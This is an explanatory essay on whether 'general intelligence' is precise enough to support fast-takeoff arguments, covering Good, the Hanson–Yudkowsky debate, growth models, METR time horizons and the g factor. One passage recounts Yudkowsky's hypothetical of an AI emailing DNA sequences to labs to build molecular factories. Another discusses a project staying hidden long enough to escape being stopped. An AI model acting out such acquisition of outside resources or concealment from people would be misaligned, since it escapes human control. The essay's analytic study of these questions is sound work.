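# Can general intelligence be defined precisely enough to support arguments for a fast AI takeoff?

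## What is a fast takeoff, and what does the argument assume about intelligence?

A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level artificial intelligence to AI far beyond human ability within hours to months. People who expect one usually argue that building AI takes intelligence, so an AI good enough at that work could build a more capable AI, which could build a more capable one again. Writers call this process recursive self-improvement, and its runaway version an intelligence explosion. Whether one could happen depends on hardware, money, experiments and much else. It also depends on what "intelligence" means, because the argument treats general intelligence (one ability, or one bundle of abilities, behind performance at many different mental tasks) as something a machine can have more or less of.

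I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defended a very fast version against the economist Robin Hanson, who expects machine intelligence to speed up the whole economy and doubts that one system would race ahead alone. Their blog posts appeared together as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). The philosophers David Chalmers, in a 2010 paper, and Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, took the argument into academic writing. The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the idea that intelligence is a single boundless power that can solve any problem. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that nobody has adequately justified the growth rates the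 argument assumes.

The dispute continues. In September 2026 a group of AI pioneers and executives warned that the world is not ready for a rapid intelligence explosion, as Olson (2026) reported in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*. A day earlier, Ramez Naam (2026) had made the case for scepticism in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*.

### Good's argument, step by step

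Good makes the argument in a single paragraph, which Yudkowsky (2013) quotes near the start of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, his own attempt to make the idea rigorous. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. Good concludes that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before the end of the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. He was wrong about that, but the argument doesn't depend on the date.

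Spelled out, with the unstated parts filled in, the argument runs like this:

1. People build a machine that exceeds every person at all intellectual work. (Intelligence here means ability at everything.)
2. Designing machines is intellectual work. (Skill at design is one part of intelligence.)
3. So the machine designs a better machine than people could. (Better means more intelligent, but Good does not specify at what.)
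4. The step repeats, each machine designing a better one. (The only part of intelligence at work here is skill at designing machines.)
5. The gains are large, quick and broad, so that machines soon far exceed people at nearly everything. (Intelligence means ability at everything again.)

Good states the first three premises more or less outright. He only implies the repetition with the word "explosion", though he states it more plainly in his abstract, where he writes that ultraintelligent machines will design all the later ones. The last premise causes most of the difficulty. Good gives no timescale, and a machine that can design a better one might design one that is only slightly better, whose successor is an even smaller improvement. That series could go on forever without anything one would call an explosion.

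Later writers are more specific about what "large" means, and Thorstad collects a few of their targets. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel's target is a machine with a hundred to a thousand times the human level of general intelligence (two to three orders of magnitude). Chalmers considers a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), one of his posts in the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky describes recursive self-improvement as an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms, and he compares the effect to reinvesting the interest on a bond instead of spending it. Newer accounts define the process more loosely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that Good's idea concerns feedback in the development of a technology and does not require one program to edit its own code. AI agents, human researchers, automated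 tests and data centres could form the loop together, as long as the improvements from one round add to the capacity for making improvements in the next.

### Skill at AI research and skill at everything else

The argument uses "intelligence" to mean both the skill at AI research that lets each machine design a better one and the skill at everything else that would make the result so important. Good's definition makes the difference easy to miss, because a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual work surpasses them at both. But the definition covers only the first machine, so it leaves open whether a successor that is better at designing machines is also better at medicine or diplomacy.

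AI systems could get better at AI research without getting better at other work, or the reverse. In the first case, each system would be better than the last at writing training code and finding efficient designs for neural networks. A computer can check that sort of work quickly, so progress would be rapid. But skill at negotiating a treaty or running a biology laboratory might depend on data and practice that this work doesn't supply, so the systems could keep making AI software more efficient without gaining those skills. In the reverse case, each generation would be better at medicine and law but no better at AI research, so AI would improve only as fast as human researchers could improve it.

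In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky expects "the real FOOM" once an AI is smart enough to do AI theory. ("Foom" is his and Hanson's word for a sudden, runaway rise in an AI's capability.) The AI would have to be able to rewrite *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard textbook of the field, and not just its own source code. He thinks this skill ought to appear at around the time the AI's architecture can handle what humans handle, but he admits that he doesn't trust this hunch and has nothing better to go on. His argument depends heavily on it, because it is his reason for expecting an AI that can do AI research to have general intelligence too.

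Yudkowsky also draws on evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share 95% of their DNA, by his figure, and their brains have much the same gross anatomy, yet only humans have built a technological civilisation. He suggests that general intelligence may have a threshold, where adding one last component makes a mind far more powerful. If so, research skill might jump along with every other ability. He calls this only a light suggestion, because the two lineages split long enough ago for many separate adaptations to accumulate. He also concedes that the comparison may not apply to AI, since programmers rather than evolution build it.

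Researchers still don't know whether advances in AI research can translate into broader growth in capability. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of recursive self-improvement, leaves the question to future work. Even research skill may be less unified than it seems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that a change to one component of a system does not necessarily improve the system's general research ability.

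*Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in November 2026 that the rate of progress in AI research and development at the company Anthropic had roughly doubled since October 2025. METR credited most of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI, though the post notes that the published version leaves out many data points that Anthropic would not let METR share. The findings are real evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development, but not yet evidence about the breadth of its abilities. The post suggests that breadth comes instead from simulated workplaces used for training. Specialist companies hire experts, for example in cross-border corporate buyouts, to build these environments with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. AI laboratories buy thousands of them to train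 their systems, and AI agents are now speeding up every part of this process. Machines could therefore become very broad very quickly, but task by task, and invertedpassion expects the end product to be jagged, meaning far above humans at some tasks and weaker at others.

### How fast, how local, how broad

People who disagree about takeoff often have different questions in mind, such as how quickly AI improves, whether one project gets far ahead of everyone else, or how many kinds of ability rise. The answer to one question doesn't determine the answers to the others.

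On speed, most of the vocabulary comes from Bostrom. He measures the time from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, a level far beyond any human. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to his book, gives his categories:

| Takeoff | Time from human level to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Fast | Minutes to days |
| Moderate | Months or years |
| Slow | Decades or centuries |

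Thorstad reports that Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is highly likely. In 2008, Yudkowsky described a takeoff in the same range; by "fast" he meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the debate written about fifteen years later, quotes this passage as the summary of his position.

But Yudkowsky wrote later in the debate that a foom lasting two years would still be fast enough for the argument. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year in which to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult but is hardly unheard of (the full exchange is in Hanson and Yudkowsky). So the speed the argument requires depends partly on what everyone else can see and do in the meantime.

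Expectations have since moved towards slower takeoffs. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, few people today think an overnight takeoff is plausible, because experiments still take time to run. The article's scenario, which Bostrom would call moderate, compresses three years of AI progress into one, starting from models around human level. If 10 million digital workers were running at the start, about 270 million smarter ones could be running a year later. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) finds that the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes is pivotal to how explosive the process can get.

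All of these timescales are meant to be measured from the point at which AI reaches "human level". A reader commenting under *Hard Takeoff* asked why that point had not already passed, since people had been using artificial intelligence for more than fifty years and machines already beat humans in many domains. To answer, one has to say which abilities count towards human level, and how to weigh them when a machine is superhuman at some and hopeless at others. Even the definition of takeoff speed therefore depends on the concept of general intelligence.

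How far one project pulls ahead is a separate question. A takeoff is local if a single project leaves the rest of the world far behind. Yudkowsky's foom is local by definition, because he uses the term to mean an AI much smarter than anything else around, able to quickly produce technology that would take people decades. Hanson instead expects AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy to improve together. Growth would still be fast by ordinary standards. Yudkowsky cites Hanson's prediction that a world economy that includes machine intelligence would double in size every month to every year.

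Yudkowsky expected AI systems to differ so much in design that an improvement to one would be of little use to another, and that gains would therefore stay in one place. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judges that Hanson clearly won this point. The field has settled overwhelmingly on one type of neural network, the transformer, and an improvement to transformers helps with speech, text and images alike. This is evidence against Yudkowsky's 2008 view, although it is weaker evidence about a laboratory that keeps its best methods secret.

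Breadth is the hardest assumption to see, because the scenarios tend to leave it unstated. Yudkowsky sketches an intelligence explosion in which an AI rewrites its own software or gets hold of much more computing power, then works out how to predict the structure of proteins. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make molecules to order, some of them within seventy-two hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories. The AI starts with programming but soon needs biochemistry, engineering and presumably some skill at dealing with suppliers. Someone who thinks of intelligence as a single ability will hardly notice these changes of subject, but each step needs a separate justification if intelligence is many abilities.

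### Where the critics aim

These distinctions help separate the critics' objections. Hanson mostly objects to locality. Pinker objects to breadth and to the concept of intelligence behind it, and Thorstad objects to sustained, accelerating growth. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) sorts the critical literature into doubts about growth, bottlenecks such as computing power, limits on how far a system can improve itself, and complaints about how people argue for catastrophic risk. It has no separate category for doubts about what "intelligence" is.

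Thorstad shows how someone can reject the conclusion without touching the concept. He observes that Good's claim reads most naturally if there is an unambiguous concept of general intelligence and it applies to machines. He knows that several philosophers and scientists doubt this, and he calls their concerns "well taken". But those doubts are controversial, and he thinks the falsity of the hypothesis should not be. So he grants the concept for the sake of argument, grants too that machines may approach human intelligence, and aims his case at the growth claims. (He also mentions, citing Chalmers, that one might be able to restate the argument without general intelligence at all.)

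Thorstad makes one exception, for defenders of the hypothesis who put numbers on past progress, claiming for example that machine intelligence has grown by a factor of thirty-three million in fifty years. He thinks it is fair to ask what they mean by intelligence, and how a figure that large could be true in that sense and still support their argument.

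## What kind of quantity would intelligence have to be?

Someone who claims that machine intelligence has grown thirty-three-million-fold, or that it will soon be a thousand times the human level, is treating intelligence as a quantity, like length or temperature. The takeoff argument does the same thing less openly. It compares machines with people and each machine with its predecessor, and concludes that the gap will widen faster and faster. A measure of intelligence could support all of that only if it met five requirements:

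1. It applies to people and machines alike.
2. It ranks them, so that of any two, either one scores higher or they tie.
3. Claims about its growth stay true when the scale changes, or else rest on a scale that someone can justify.
4. A higher value causes better AI research.
5. A higher value brings gains across many tasks.

The measure has to apply to people as well as machines because a takeoff starts from "human level". The number of transistors in a chip, for example, can be used to rank machines but not to place people in that ranking.

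Systems with uneven abilities are hard to rank. Suppose one system scores 90 on mathematical proofs and 30 on negotiation, while another scores 50 and 60. If both tests count equally, the first system is ahead, with an average of 60 against 55. If negotiation counts three times as much, the second is ahead, with 57.5 against 45. Ord points out that any overall ranking requires agreement on these weights, and researchers don't yet agree on what to weigh. Most AI tests measure a system's skills, but the AI researcher François Chollet thinks intelligence is how efficiently a system learns them.

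The causal requirement rules out measures that merely correlate with research skill. A model's release date is a good guide to how well it does AI research, but changing an old model's date to a later one wouldn't make it better at research. Thorstad finds a related mistake in Chalmers's argument that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers's evidence is that Turing designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a difference in design ability. He thinks many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems.

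Breadth must be a separate requirement because a narrow measure, such as a test of skill at writing training code, could meet all the others.

That leaves the requirement about scale. Ord considers this problem much less widely recognised than the disagreement over what intelligence is.

### Ordinal and cardinal measures

An ordinal measure only ranks things. The finishing order of a race is ordinal because it doesn't show whether the winner beat the runner-up by a second or a minute. A cardinal measure also makes the size of differences or ratios meaningful, as the runners' times do.

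On some scales, differences are meaningful but ratios are not. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, because zero Celsius is only the freezing point of water. Warming from 10 to 20 degrees is a rise of 100% in Celsius, 36% in Fahrenheit (from 50 to 68) and about 3.5% in kelvins. Only the kelvin percentage is meaningful, because that scale starts at absolute zero. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) uses temperature to make the same point about AI. Claims that AI is improving exponentially, or that one model is ten times better than another, require a scale with a true zero, and Lewis argues that nobody has one for AI capability.

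The same distinction applies to "growth rate", which can be relative or absolute. Thorstad explains that in the usual, relative sense, going from 1 to 2 units of intelligence is the same growth as going from 2 to 4. In the absolute sense, it is the same as going from 2 to 3. Measuring absolute growth requires only units of constant size, but measuring relative growth also requires a true zero.

Test scores are cardinal in the sense that 6 correct answers out of 10 is 50% more than 4, but it would be absurd to conclude that the student who got 6 is 50% better at mathematics. Lewis describes two steps between a score and ability, the first from the score to whatever the test measures and the second from there to what people care about. Both steps can be loose and still preserve a ranking, but they have to be almost exact to preserve how much better one person is than another. They are almost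 exact in sprinting, where someone who takes twice as long over 100 metres is about half as fast.

Physicists eventually justified the Kelvin scale with thermodynamics, a theory whose laws give absolute temperature a definite role. Lewis suggests that intelligence may still need a theory of that kind. He also suggests that people should read less into talk of "AI capability".

### The growth equation

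Mathematical models of an intelligence explosion assume a cardinal measure from the start. In the common version, which Ord sets out, A stands for an AI system's capability and t for time:

dA/dt = kA^r

The left-hand side is the speed at which capability rises. On the right, k is a positive constant, and r determines how strongly current capability affects that speed. Doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^r.

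| Value of r | Effect of doubling A on the speed of improvement | How A grows |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Speed falls | More and more slowly |
| 0 | No effect | In a straight line |
| Between 0 and 1 | Speed rises but less than doubles | Faster than a straight line, slower than an exponential |
| 1 | Speed doubles | Exponentially |
| Above 1 | Speed more than doubles | Hyperbolically, reaching infinity at a finite date |

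When r is exactly 1, A doubles at regular intervals. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the intervals shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time. A therefore grows without limit as a definite date approaches, which mathematicians call a singularity.

Exponential growth is often too slow for an intelligence explosion. Thorstad calculates that intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold at 2% a year, and twenty years even if it doubled every two years. The most common model is therefore hyperbolic. In Bostrom's version, as Thorstad reports it, the first doubling takes 7.5 months, intelligence reaches a thousand times its starting level by month 17.9, and it approaches infinity at month 18. A thousandfold rise is about ten doublings, so the nine after the first take 10.4 months in total. If every doubling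 took 7.5 months, the same rise would take more than six years.

Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. Modellers typically think the equation could fit much of the rise in intelligence and then fail, perhaps because intelligence reaches a ceiling. But even "a thousand times more intelligent" is a claim about ratios, and it has no meaning if intelligence can only be ranked.

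### What changes when the scale changes

Suppose a system's capability is A = 10/(10 − t), with t in months. This curve satisfies the growth equation with r = 2 and k = 1/10. Suppose also that A is the number of tasks the system attempts for each one it fails. Its failure rate is then 1/A, and its success rate is 1 − 1/A.

| Month | A (tasks per failure) | Base-10 logarithm of A | 1 − 1/A (success rate) |
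|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.3 | 50% |
| 9 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 9.9 | 100 | 2 | 99% |
| Approaching 10 | Towards infinity | Towards infinity | Towards 100% |

All three measures describe the same system and put its successive versions in the same order. A goes to infinity at month 10, and so does its logarithm, though the logarithm is only 2 when A is 100. The success rate, 1 − 1/A, equals t/10, so it rises in a straight line and reaches 100% at month 10, when the system stops making mistakes. The same progress therefore looks like an intelligence explosion when measured in tasks per failure and like steady improvement when measured by success rate.

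Ord makes this point with mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure, and explains it using a distinction from physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it was an artefact of his coordinates. The infinity at the centre remains in any coordinates. An infinity in a model of AI progress might likewise be an artefact of the measure used, or it might remain under any measure.

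The shape of slower growth also depends on the scale. If A grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly. In chess, the Elo rating of a player or program is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other, so a lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly, so some papers describe progress in chess as linear. Ord observes that they could equally call it exponential, because the odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

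The odds are easier to justify as a scale than most numbers, since they have a true zero and a clear meaning. But Lewis doubts that even they capture what it is to be good at chess. The best programs now never lose to people, so by the odds they are infinitely better. He thinks this is less because they play brilliant moves than because a player has to make a clear mistake to lose a high-level game, and the programs don't make any.

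Ord works out which claims about growth stay true when the scale changes. Whether growth is faster than exponential depends on the scale. If the logarithm of A grows exponentially, A itself grows as a double exponential, which eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential. The same machine's intelligence can therefore grow exponentially when measured by the logarithm of A and faster than exponentially when measured by A.

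Whether growth heads to infinity at a finite date is a sturdier matter. Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever either grows without limit, the other does too. A and its logarithm are similar, so if one reaches infinity in month 10, the other must as well. He also gives a test. If the speed of improvement is some function f(A), the time A takes to climb from its starting value A₀ to infinity is

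∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

and there is a singularity if this integral is finite. In the worked example, f(A) is A²/10 and A₀ is 1, so the integral comes to 10, the month in which A blows up. Switching to a similar measure changes the function but not the date.

If two measures aren't similar, one can go to infinity while the other stays finite, as A and 1 − 1/A do. Ord thinks this could easily happen with a narrow measure and a broad one. An AI's effective compute (its computing power, adjusted for how efficiently its software uses it) might rise without limit while its ability across all intellectual work levelled off. Much recent progress comes from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and performance may plateau where no such check exists. Such an explosion would be real, but it wouldn't meet the requirement of breadth.

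Ord's result helps defenders of a fast takeoff because they don't have to choose between a measure and its logarithm before asking whether growth is heading for infinity. But the help is limited because no real takeoff reaches infinity. Over any finite period, the right choice of scale can turn a rising curve into a straight line. For instance, one could number each level of ability by the month AI first reached it. That scale would be silly, but if we can only rank levels of ability, we have no reason to reject it.

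Every such change of scale leaves order and dates the same. Suppose that in March the best AI is worse than good human engineers at every kind of engineering, and by September it is better than all of them. That would be true on any scale that preserved the ranking, but whether "engineering ability grew a thousandfold" would depend on the scale. An ordinal measure is therefore enough to describe a takeoff after it has happened. But people use the growth equation to predict one, and r has no fixed value until someone has chosen a scale. Recent economic models avoid this problem by using A to measure an AI's computational efficiency instead of its intelligence. Ord adds that a true singularity would also require the time for each cycle of improvement to shrink towards zero.

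### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of AI progress, expresses an AI's ability as a length of human working time, so it has a true zero and familiar units. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current method.

Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed at each task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, with the AI's chance of success falling as the human time rises. The AI's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

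A two-hour horizon therefore means that an AI has roughly even odds of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. It doesn't mean that the AI can work unattended for two hours, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The odds are an average across tasks, and they vary widely from one task to another. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR, on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

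Horizons have grown very quickly. Kwa, West and colleagues found that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching around 110 minutes with OpenAI's o3. A year later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after it, at about twelve. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information for both figures, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

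The longest horizons are the least certain. Cotra's estimate of twelve hours had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the AI had nearly run out of tasks hard enough to test it. METR warned that any value above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it had then. Part of the difficulty is that few people will do tasks this long. When it enlarged the set in January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and used estimates for the others. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer.

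The growth rate is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR may have used stronger professionals on the harder tasks, and this possible bias remains untested.

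This makes the doubling time robust to measurement errors, but it doesn't make equal multiples of human time equal steps in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty barely changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, then rises for longer tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore a much smaller step in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

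Lewis objects to treating time horizons as amounts of capability. If capability were proportional to time horizon, the seven hours that Opus 4.6 gained over Opus 4.5 would be a bigger advance than all the progress up to Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of only five hours. He also finds that the horizon is close to an exponential function of an AI's plain score on METR's tasks. He thinks this is probably because human completion times tend to multiply as tasks get harder. Steady gains in score would then appear as exponential gains in hours, much as steady gains in Elo are exponential gains in odds. AI systems have become far better at software work in a short time, but there is no special reason to treat either score or horizon as the measure of how much more intelligent they have become.

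The time horizon is also not meant to measure general ability. METR denies that an AI with a two-hour horizon can do every intellectual task that takes a person two hours. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. AI agents also do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check scores it.

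The gap extends to AI research, the work on which the takeoff argument most depends. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems for the November update, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark figures with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from general test scores are 33 times as long as the horizon for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. Those extrapolations aren't METR's own measurements, so the comparison is weaker evidence against METR than against people who extend its trend to real research.

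Ord argues that time horizon behaves somewhat like mean time between failures, so it would become infinite if an AI completed tasks of this kind every time, however long they were. That AI might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning as it worked, and another system might solve much harder problems of the same kind with far less computing power.

### What could a 33-million-fold gain mean?

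Thorstad gets his figure of 33 million from the growth in the number of transistors in the best circuits, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years, which he expects many readers to find implausible. He concludes that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. As evidence he cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance.

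This evidence also depends on the choice of scale. The chess and Go results are measured in Elo, where a linear gain is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. Thorstad invites anyone who dislikes his metrics to supply others that show consistent exponential growth, and says nobody has supplied a plausible one. He was writing in 2024, about a year before METR introduced the time horizon, which his critics can now offer. But Thorstad could reply, as Lewis does, that the time horizon grows exponentially only because it is measured in hours. The hardware figure depends on scale too. A thirty-three-million-fold increase is about twenty-five doublings, so someone who counted doublings would report a gain of twenty-five steps from the same chips.

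Whatever the metric, people who claim such an enormous gain still have to say what they mean by intelligence. Thorstad also wants them to explain why gains in intelligence in that sense would bring proportional gains in the ability to design intelligent machines, and why a machine with several orders of magnitude more of it than the average person would have the godlike powers people attribute to it. The number of transistors would be a clear definition, but by that definition computers became millions of times more intelligent over decades in which they could do no AI research on their own.

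## Does the human g factor show that intelligence is one thing?

Psychologists have measured human intelligence for more than a century, and they have good evidence for something general. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a single number, the g factor, summarises this tendency. That makes g the natural starting point for a measure that could support the takeoff argument. Whether g can support the argument depends on why the tendency exists, and psychologists still disagree about that.

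### Spearman's schoolboys

The English psychologist Charles Spearman described the pattern in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). He took 22 boys at a preparatory school who were learning music and ranked them in four school subjects, in musical ability and by how small a difference in pitch they could hear. He then calculated the correlation between each pair of rankings. A correlation of 0 means one ranking doesn't help predict the other, and 1 means they match perfectly.

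| | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Maths | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Some are surprising. For instance, musical ability correlated more strongly with classics than with the ability to hear differences in pitch.

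To extract a factor from a table like this, a statistician puts all six scores on a common scale and finds the weighted sum that varies most from boy to boy. This sum is called the first principal component. If the scores were unrelated, no weighted sum could account for more than a sixth of the total variance in the scores. In Spearman's table, the best one accounts for about 68%. Each test's correlation with the factor is called its loading, and the loadings here range from 0.94 for classics to 0.72 for music.

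Spearman's argument relied on a more specific pattern. The correlations shrink in nearly the same order in every row and column, as one would expect if a single factor produced them all. The correlation between two tests would then be the product of their loadings on that factor, so dividing the classics correlation with a third subject by the maths correlation with it should give the same ratio for every subject. The ratio is 1.24 for French, 1.22 for English and 1.24 for music, but 1.47 for pitch.

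Spearman concluded that all branches of intellectual activity share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)". His wording left open whether there is one function or several, the question behind most of the later dispute. He declined to discuss what the function was, and only later suggested that it was a kind of mental energy.

### What later testing added

Later researchers have confirmed the positive manifold many times, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews this work. The first component of a set of mental tests typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in people's scores, so a single number leaves about half of the differences between people unexplained. Someone with a high g can still be poor at a particular thing, and Spearman noted that the best musician in his school was far from the top intellectually.

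The psychologist John Carroll surveyed the factor studies in 1993 and arranged human abilities in a hierarchy, with narrow abilities at the bottom and broad ones above them. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised knowledge (what a person has learned). They also correlate with one another, and g, at the top, summarises those correlations.

Two findings make it hard to dismiss g as an accident of test design. Krakauer reports that when researchers extracted g from different sets of tests, built independently to measure different abilities, the resulting factors correlated at above 0.95. The g factor also predicts academic achievement, job performance, income, health and longevity, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (2021). The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that about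 half of the variance in test intelligence is stable from age 11 to about 80.

### A summary or a cause?

All of this evidence concerns g as a statistic. A further claim is that g is a cause, a single thing in the head that people have more or less of and that makes them better or worse at everything. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) call the statistic psychometric g and the cause psychological g. They consider psychometric g well established and psychological g much more controversial.

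In 1950, the educational psychologist Godfrey Thomson compared factors such as g to a cost-of-living index, in a passage quoted in *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025). Such an index is useful and predicts whether people will ask for higher wages, but a government can't lower it directly. It has to lower the price of something, such as bread or rent. Thomson suggested that factors might be no more real than an index or an average, though he allowed that g might be real in the sense of being useful and influential.

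The takeoff argument requires g to be a cause of abilities. If g is like an index, an AI can't become better at everything by raising its g. It has to improve particular abilities, and then it matters which ones it improves and how much improving one helps the rest.

The simplest explanation of the positive manifold is a common cause. Psychologists have proposed mental speed, working memory, brain size, the efficiency of neurons and the brain's ability to rewire itself. Van der Maas and colleagues accept that there is ample evidence that these play a major role in intelligence, but note that researchers haven't agreed on any of them as the single cause of g. Tredoux, for example, gives a correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and intelligence among adults, which means that brain size is associated with only about 16% of the variance in intelligence (0.4 squared).

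### Thomson's dice

Thomson showed that the positive manifold doesn't require a common cause. His argument in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916) begins with dice. If you throw a handful of dice, then leave half of them on the table and throw the rest again, the two totals will have a correlation of one-half over many repetitions, because they share half their dice.

Thomson then designed ten imaginary mental tests, each scored by adding up dice. Some dice counted towards several tests, but none counted towards more than five, so nothing resembling a general ability was present. He and his students threw 5,220 dice to produce scores for 36 imaginary boys. The correlations between the tests still passed the check that Spearman then used to detect a general factor. A perfect result on this check is 1, and the average result for the dice tests was 1.04.

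In later versions, each test draws at random on a large pool of small mental processes, which Thomson called bonds. Suppose the mind has 100 modules, each doing one kind of mental work. The strength of each module varies across people by the same amount and independently of the others. A person's score on each test is the sum of their strengths in 50 modules chosen at random for that test.

- Two tests share 25 modules on average, since each of the 50 modules in one test has an even chance of being in the other.
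- The correlation between two tests is the number of shared modules divided by the number in each, so on average it is 25/50 = 0.5. (For most pairs it falls between 0.4 and 0.6.)
- If ten tests all correlate at 0.5, the variance of the first component is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, out of a total of 10. It therefore accounts for 55% of the variance.

This is well within the range psychologists find in people, even though the example includes no general ability. Its high-g people were simply lucky in more of their modules than most people were. Hanson has also remarked in passing that a g factor would appear even if the brain's modules varied independently.

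Tredoux thinks Thomson's model amounts to Spearman's. The model assumes that any bond can help with any test, so each bond is already a small piece of general ability, and Tredoux sees no advantage in assuming "a gaggle of little gs" instead of one. The algebra supports him. In the example, each test has a correlation of 0.71 with the total strength of all 100 modules. Multiplying 0.71 by 0.71 gives 0.5, the correlation between two tests, just as it would if the total were Spearman's factor. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, agree that the two models are statistically indistinguishable, but add that they give radically different pictures of how the brain works.

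That difference is the important one for a takeoff. If g is a single cause with the same loadings, raising it by one standard deviation (the usual unit of spread) raises every test score by 0.71 standard deviations. In the module model, raising one module by a standard deviation raises about half the test scores by 0.14 standard deviations and leaves the rest unchanged. To raise every score by 0.71, all hundred modules would have to improve by a tenth of a standard deviation each. An AI trying to improve on every test would therefore have to discover how to improve one thing under the first model and a hundred separate things under the second, even though both models would produce the same table of correlations.

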